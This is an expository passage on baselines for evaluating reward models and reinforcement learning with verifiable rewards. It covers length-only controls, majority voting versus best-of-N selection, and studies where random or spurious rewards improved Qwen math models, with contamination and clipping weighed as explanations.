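One experiment supports the learned reward. On Stack, the researchers trained a reward model on length-balanced pairs and used it for PPO. The resulting answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. A reward for length could hardly have produced this result. The same change did not help on RLCD, where the answers won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

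These results are from 2023 and cover small language models and reward models that were 61.5% to 80% accurate. They show that a gain from reinforcement learning is not enough evidence that the reward model judges content, but they don't establish that a word count could replace current reward models. Some experiments use an even weaker substitute than a word count, assigning rewards at random during training.

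### A length-only control for reweighted training data

*Patterning in Practice* uses a length-only control for a different purpose. Its method, patterning, reduces a reward model's bias by giving every training pair its own weight. After training a reward model, Wang, Donoway and Murfet sampled many slightly altered versions of it and measured how each training pair's loss varied with the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. They then estimated how increasing a pair's weight would change each loss, calculated weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model.

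On a model with 9 billion parameters, accuracy on the Hard split rose by 14.2 points on average across five training runs. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on Easy and by 1.4 on RewardBench 2. The researchers chose the weights to improve accuracy on Hard, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent test, although they also consulted it when choosing their settings.

The weights were lower for pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, with a correlation of −0.228. This raised the question of whether counting words would have been enough. The control therefore made each weight depend only on the difference in word count, and left pairs with unusually large differences at a weight of 1. Each version in this comparison had a single training run:

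| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights raised the score on Hard by 30.0 points but lowered it on Easy by 41.3 and on RewardBench 2 by 9.4. The new model did better when the right answer had the plainer style, so the control had reversed the bias instead of removing it.

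The control was much too strong to be a fair rival. Its formula was

weight = 0.966 − (0.563 / 0.228) × *z* = 0.966 − 2.47*z*

where *z* is the length advantage of the chosen answer, in standard deviations from the average. The numbers 0.966 and 0.563 are the mean and standard deviation of patterning's weights. For *z* above 0.39 the weight is negative, and the researchers handled negative weights by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. The control therefore trained the model to prefer the rejected answer in many pairs. In patterning's own weights, the part that follows length changes by only 0.228 × 0.563, or 0.13, per standard deviation, about a nineteenth as much.

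Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that they did not tune the length-only weights, and that another multiplier might give a stable trade-off. They did try several settings for patterning. If all the effects of the length-only weights shrank in proportion until the gain on Hard matched patterning's 12.2 points, Easy would fall by about 17 points and RewardBench 2 by about 4, compared with 13.6 and 1.5 for patterning. Patterning would still be ahead, but by too little to be confirmed by a single run, and weaker length weights might do less harm than this proportional estimate.

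A second set of weights, calculated separately for each subject area, gives better evidence that patterning does more than correct for length. These weights had almost no correlation with length, yet accuracy on Hard rose by 10.2 points and the RM-Bench average by 1.7, though the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3. A tuned length rule would still be worth testing, because patterning took about 2,000 GPU-hours to calculate the effects of the training pairs, while counting words takes almost no computation.

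### Choosing among several answers

In best-of-*N* sampling, a language model writes *N* answers to the same prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The trivial baseline is to pick one of those answers at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses this random pick as the zero point when comparing reward models that choose among eight answers.

For questions with a definite answer, majority vote is a harder baseline to beat. It picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model, so the compute saved on scoring can be used to generate more answers. If scoring an answer takes *s* times as much compute as generating it, a fair comparison sets best-of-*N* against a vote among *N*(1 + *s*) answers.

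Processing a token takes computation roughly in proportion to a model's size, so in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, scoring an answer with the 8B reward model took about 6.5 times as much computation as writing it with Llama-3.2-1B. Best-of-8 therefore took about as much computation as writing 60 answers without scoring them. Xu and colleagues compared it only with no selection, so its gain of 10.4 points may be no larger than the gain from a vote among 60 answers. The 1.5B reward model added only about a fifth to the computation used by the 7B generator.

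*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared voting with having a language model write eight answers and choose the best one itself. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the same number of generated tokens, voting was 2.4 to 14.1 points more accurate across six settings, and the difference was significant in three. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3B model scored 84.0% when it chose its own best answer, 88.9% with voting and 84.4% with a single answer, so its choice was no better than a random pick. These judges were not trained as reward models, so the result is weak evidence about judges that are.

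Trained verifiers have beaten simple baselines in some comparisons. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that a process reward model beat majority vote when both chose from the same solutions to mathematics problems. That comparison matched the number of samples but not the total computation.

Voting also has a weakness that a good reward model could correct. If a language model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among very many samples is almost always wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of 198 hard science questions for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another. Using the answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single sample. Choosing with three simple signals,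 including agreement between samples, did not achieve this improvement.

Always taking a vote among a model's sampled answers can be a weak baseline as well as a wasteful one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested small models on mathematics. An ideal rule that voted only when voting helped was 1.09 to 1.74 times as accurate as always voting with five samples, and used 23% to 30% of the computation. That rule needs to know the right answers, but a practical one based on the model's first answer still cut computation by 36% to 79%.

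Reward scores and votes can also work together. Best-of-*N* fails whenever one wrong answer gets the highest score. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) repeatedly draws a small subset of the answers, takes the highest-scoring answer from each, and picks the most common answer among these winners. With 16 answers and subsets of four, a single overrated answer appears in only about a quarter of the subsets, so it cannot decide the vote alone. The method still needs the reward model to raise the share of right answers among the winners.

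### Choosing answers across prompts

Filtering a training set requires comparing answers to different prompts, which majority vote cannot do. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used each of six reward models to select the best 30% of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a selection based on the ratings themselves. The reward models achieved 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

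Pairwise accuracy doesn't change when the same amount is added to the scores of all the answers to a prompt, so it can't show whether a reward model gets the average score for that prompt right. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore trained some reward models to match the average rating of each prompt's answers as well as the differences between them. In one control they shuffled the averages among prompts, and in another they left the averages out.

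With 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on the correct averages selected answers rated 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model trained on shuffled averages, and 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model trained without averages. Both uncertainty intervals excluded zero, and the difference had the same sign in all five training runs. The gain therefore came from matching the averages to the correct prompts, not just from the extra term in the training objective. The model trained without averages had the highest pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3% for the model with correct averages, so choosing a reward model by pairwise accuracy would have meant choosing one that selected lower-rated answers.

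## Training on random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check answers instead of a reward model trained on preferences. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final result, compares it with the answer key and returns 1 or 0. If the language model's test score rises after training, researchers usually assume that the model learned from the difference between right and wrong answers. A substitution ablation can test this assumption by replacing the checker with a coin flip.

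### From a checked answer to an update

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, starts by sampling a group of answers to the same problem, often 16. The checker gives each answer a reward *r*, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

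The update makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more probable and the tokens in the other answers less probable. To save computation, the algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that wrote them. For each token, let *ρ* be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training raises the average of

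min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With *ε* = 0.2, a token in a rewarded answer stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%. A token in an unrewarded answer stops affecting it after a 20% fall. Clipping therefore prevents a single batch from changing the model too much.

### What remains when the reward is a coin flip

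Suppose a coin flip sets each answer's reward, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average advantage of any answer is then zero, whatever the answer contains. Without clipping, the expected update is this average multiplied by a quantity that does not depend on the coin, so it is also zero. This holds even for a strong model that is usually right, because on average the updates that discourage its unrewarded right answers cancel those that reinforce its rewarded ones.

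Even when the expected update is zero, each update moves the model in a random direction, so it can drift far over a training run.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, gives a more general rule. The expected learning signal is proportional to the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. This difference is Peirce's score for tornado forecasts, applied to a reward. A coin flip scores zero, even if the coin is biased. In one study the survey cites, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on the MATH-500 test set when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. It learned nothing when the rewards for half of the questions were reversed.

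Clipping can break the symmetry. If a token's probability has already risen by more than 20%, clipping removes the upward push from rewarded answers but keeps the downward push from unrewarded ones, so the average push is downward. If the probability has fallen by more than 20%, clipping does the reverse, and the average push is upward. For smaller changes, the pushes still cancel.

Clipping might favour tokens that were already probable. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, clipping pushes it up when it falls below 0.68 but can never push it down, because its probability would first have to reach 1.02. If a token starts at 0.02, clipping pushes it down as soon as it passes 0.024. Rare tokens therefore have little room to rise, and training may strengthen the model's existing tendencies. If those tendencies lead to right answers, its accuracy could improve even though the rewards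 contain no information.

### Random, format-only and wrong-answer rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with correct rewards and with several substitutes. The random reward was a fair coin flip. The prompt asked for the final result in a box, and the format-only reward went to any answer that put something in one. The majority-vote reward used the most common of 64 answers from the model before this training as the answer key. The wrong-answer reward used only problems where that most common answer was wrong, and went to answers that matched it.

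The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and trained for 300 steps:

| Reward | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 93% |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format only | 13.8 | 47% |

On this test, rewarding correct answers raised the model's score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Random rewards still raised it by 15 to 20 points when the probability of a reward was changed to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, although at 0.001 about 98% of groups contain no rewarded answer and so have no effect.

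The success of the wrong-answer reward has several possible explanations. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong results were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound. An answer also had to contain a readable final result to match, which made the reward partly a format reward. Some of the "wrong" labels may even have been right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that built its labels similarly, from a model's own wrong answers, and 16.4% of those labels were correct. The training problems also differed between the runs being compared, because the wrong-answer run used only those that the vote had got wrong.

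Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Model size also seemed to matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math needed about 100 steps before random rewards helped, and then gained only 4.9 points on a set of contest problems.

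The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's release, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, while the other types of reward changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

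### Clipping and existing habits

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning and predicts the output, since it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping made the model write code more often and that this improved its accuracy. The same effect would not help Llama or OLMo2-7B, which write no code on these problems, or a fine-tuned version of OLMo2 that writes code in 98% of its answers but is right more often without it.

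The shift to code cannot explain the whole gain in a simple way. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of code to 95.6% would give

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% = 59.5%

which is 10 points above the start, or about half of the 21.4. This is only a rough estimate, because the problems on which the model first used code may have been easier than the others.

Further experiments suggest that writing code helps, but that other behaviors do too. When the researchers gave the format reward only to answers without Python, the gain disappeared, but the wrong-answer reward still produced a gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

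The evidence that clipping causes the improvement is weaker. With clipping, random rewards improved accuracy consistently across repeated runs. Without clipping, accuracy did not improve on average, but the two ways of avoiding clipping gave different results. Changing the batch sizes to allow only one update per batch kept accuracy stable, but it also cut the number of updates to an eighth. Turning clipping off in the code kept the number of updates the same, and some of those runs reached high accuracy.

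*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and found almost the reverse. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. The model's answers became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in both cases, so clipping is not necessary for the gain. It might still contribute under some settings.

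They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is less convincing than the experiments, because with random rewards the unclipped part averages zero. Over *n* updates, the total of random changes grows in proportion to √*n*, while the total of consistent changes grows in proportion to *n*. Consistent changes one seventeenth the size would match the random ones after 17², or 289, updates, and the runs in *Spurious Rewards* lasted 300 steps. The calculation shows that clipping is a small part of any one update, but doesn't rule out a large effect over a whole run.

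The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and say that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Gains without any training

If random rewards mainly bring out a habit, a prompt might bring it out without any training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 64.4%. Replacing the standard instructions with meaningless Latin placeholder text raised it to 68.8%, higher than with any of the sensible prompts that Shao and colleagues tried.

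The model trained on random rewards finished at 70.8%, 2.0 points above the untrained model with the Latin text. The model trained on correct rewards finished at 78.5%, 9.7 points above the same baseline. A score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so the 2.0-point gap could easily be chance. However, choosing the best of several prompts on the test set favours the untrained model, and meaningless text did not always help.

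*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with a different change to the prompt. The official chat template, a standard frame of markers and instructions around the question, substantially lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its accuracy without the template. The low starting score therefore made every reward look more effective, including the correct one.

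### Test problems in the training data

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards mainly to contamination, which means that the model had already seen the test problems during its original training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. They also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer to the full problem:

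| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rest of problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer | Llama3.1-8B, rest of problem | Llama3.1-8B, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench is a newer set of 100 problems, released too late to be in Qwen2.5's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems but none from 2025, which fits the larger gains from random rewards on the 2024 edition. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen2.5 memorised MATH-500.

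The model had memorised the problems, but this does not prove that random rewards work by helping it recall the answers. To test this explanation, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems made of long expressions with random numbers. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve accuracy, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly lowered it.

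This experiment removed contamination, but it also replaced competition mathematics with arithmetic in both training and testing. A habit that helps with word problems, such as setting them out in code, may help less when the model has to estimate the result of a long calculation to many decimal places. Keeping the original training set and testing on newly written problems in the style of MATH-500 would better distinguish the two explanations.

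Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. After training with uninformative rewards, Qwen2.5 models predicted the answers better but the problems worse. The researchers traced this to a group of middle layers that appears to trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions, and to later layers that adjust to it. These results support recall as a cause of the gains in contaminated models, but cannot show whether random rewards would help an uncontaminated one.

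### How strong the model already is

Model strength is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had already been trained further on the output of a stronger reasoning model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and accuracy collapsed at about step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although its training data too may have included the test problems.

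The result for the smaller Qwen model suggests that contamination alone is not enough for a large gain. The result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B does not show that a gain is possible without contamination, because Chen and colleagues state that both its base model and the model it learned from show signs of contamination on MATH-500. They also report gains for QwQ-32B, which comes from the same developers as the other Qwen models, when it was trained on past AIME problems. On those harder problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only fluctuated.

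Their theory concerns how much a random reward loses compared with a correct one. If *c* of *G* answers are right, a correct reward gives them a combined advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

*c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*

Random rewards give right answers an average advantage of zero, so the expected loss is the total advantage those answers would have received from accurate rewards. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 3 if 12 are right. A model that is usually right loses less than one that is right half the time. Chen and colleagues offer this as the reason that strong models benefit more and train more smoothly.

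But the loss is also 3 if only 4 answers are right, so on this measure a weak model does as well as a strong one. They partly address this by showing that, for models that are right more than half the time, rewarding wrong answers accounts for a shrinking share of the loss. Even so, the formula describes how much less a random reward provides than a correct one, but doesn't explain where an actual improvement comes from.

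Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is reliable. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attributed reported gains to details of the algorithms and tests.

### Random tokens with and without an instruction

The most recent evidence suggests that neither contamination nor the quality of the sampled answers is a complete explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. They tested these on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

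In one experiment, they took a version from the end of the main training phase and a slightly later one, from the start of a phase with more carefully selected data. Each version wrote a set of answers. The researchers gave the answers random rewards and trained both versions on both sets, with 16 runs per combination:

| Answers written by | Version trained | Start | Mean gain in points | Best final score |
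|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more even though both versions trained on identical answers with identical rewards, so the share of right answers among those rewarded cannot be the whole explanation. However, the best scores are a poor guide to the usual effect. Most of the mean gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs came from one run, which gained 66.5 points and reached 80.0%. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points each on average. The later version's advantage is more convincing when it trained on its own answers, because those gains did not depend on a single run.

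Another experiment removed the mathematics problems from training. One set of prompts kept the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and give the answer on a final line, but replaced the problem with random tokens. The other set contained only random tokens. The rewards were random in both cases. Accuracy started at 20.5%. The best of 32 runs with the instruction reached 68.5%, while no run without it ever scored above 23%.

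The instruction can prompt the model to reason mathematically, even though it contains no information about how to solve any particular problem, and random updates may then strengthen that reasoning. It also specifies how to write the final answer, so training may only have taught the model to use that format more reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be as superficial as a better way of choosing words. Rewarding only the format, or putting a few worked examples in the prompt, would show how much of the gain a superficial change could produce.

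They describe the outcome in terms of reachability, the best performance a given kind of training can be expected to reach from a given starting point within a fixed budget. The gain from random rewards is then a lower limit on how much the model can improve without being told which answers are right. Early in training, OLMo-2 gained less than a point from either correct or random rewards. At the end of the main phase, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones 4.3. Soon after the next phase began, random rewards added 26.8 points, because four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

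The last stage was unstable. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Selecting the best run also uses the correct answers, because the runs must be graded on the test to find the best one. The average over all runs is therefore the fairer measure of what random rewards achieve.

### Comparisons for a new reward

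To credit a gain to a new reward, researchers need at least two baselines, the untrained model with a good prompt and the same model trained on random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat adding worked examples to the prompt, which involves no training. Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH-500 in *Spurious Rewards*, but at 4.82% in the study with reversed rewards. Most of a gain from 4.82% could come from the model learning to give answers in the expected form. Researchers should choose the prompt using problems outside the test set.

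The random-reward run is a control for training, as a placebo re-run is for testing. It needs the same training problems, number of steps and tuning as the run with the new reward, and a stopping rule fixed in advance. Each reward also needs several runs, so that their averages can be compared. A format-only reward is also worth including, since it often takes just as little compute and does teach the model something.

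Training with correct rewards shows how much improvement is possible. A skill score can then measure what a new reward achieves, using the result from random rewards as the baseline and the result from correct rewards in place of a perfect score.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem with its correct answer raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 26.0 points. This is 89% of the gain from the full set of correct answers, but the skill score is only (26.0 − 21.4)/(29.1 − 21.4), or 60%. The skill score for majority-vote rewards is 74%. Both scores are very uncertain, because the gains from random and correct rewards differ by only 7.7 points and each accuracy has a standard error of about two points.

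The comparison is more informative on a model that improves with correct rewards but not with random ones, such as OLMo2-7B. A new reward that improves such a model is more likely to contain useful information. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, the single-problem method and one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority vote on the test problems. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often gave no gain on others. Even Llama and OLMo models have improved with random rewards under some conditions, so a result on one model family is not enough, and every model tested needs a random-reward run.

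The test problems should be newer than the model and similar in kind to the training problems. The 2025 AIME is new enough but has too few problems to detect a modest difference. Researchers can generate unlimited uncontaminated arithmetic problems, but results on these are weak evidence of ability in competition mathematics. If they use an older test, they can at least check how often the model completes problems from their opening words, and report results with and without the problems it can complete.
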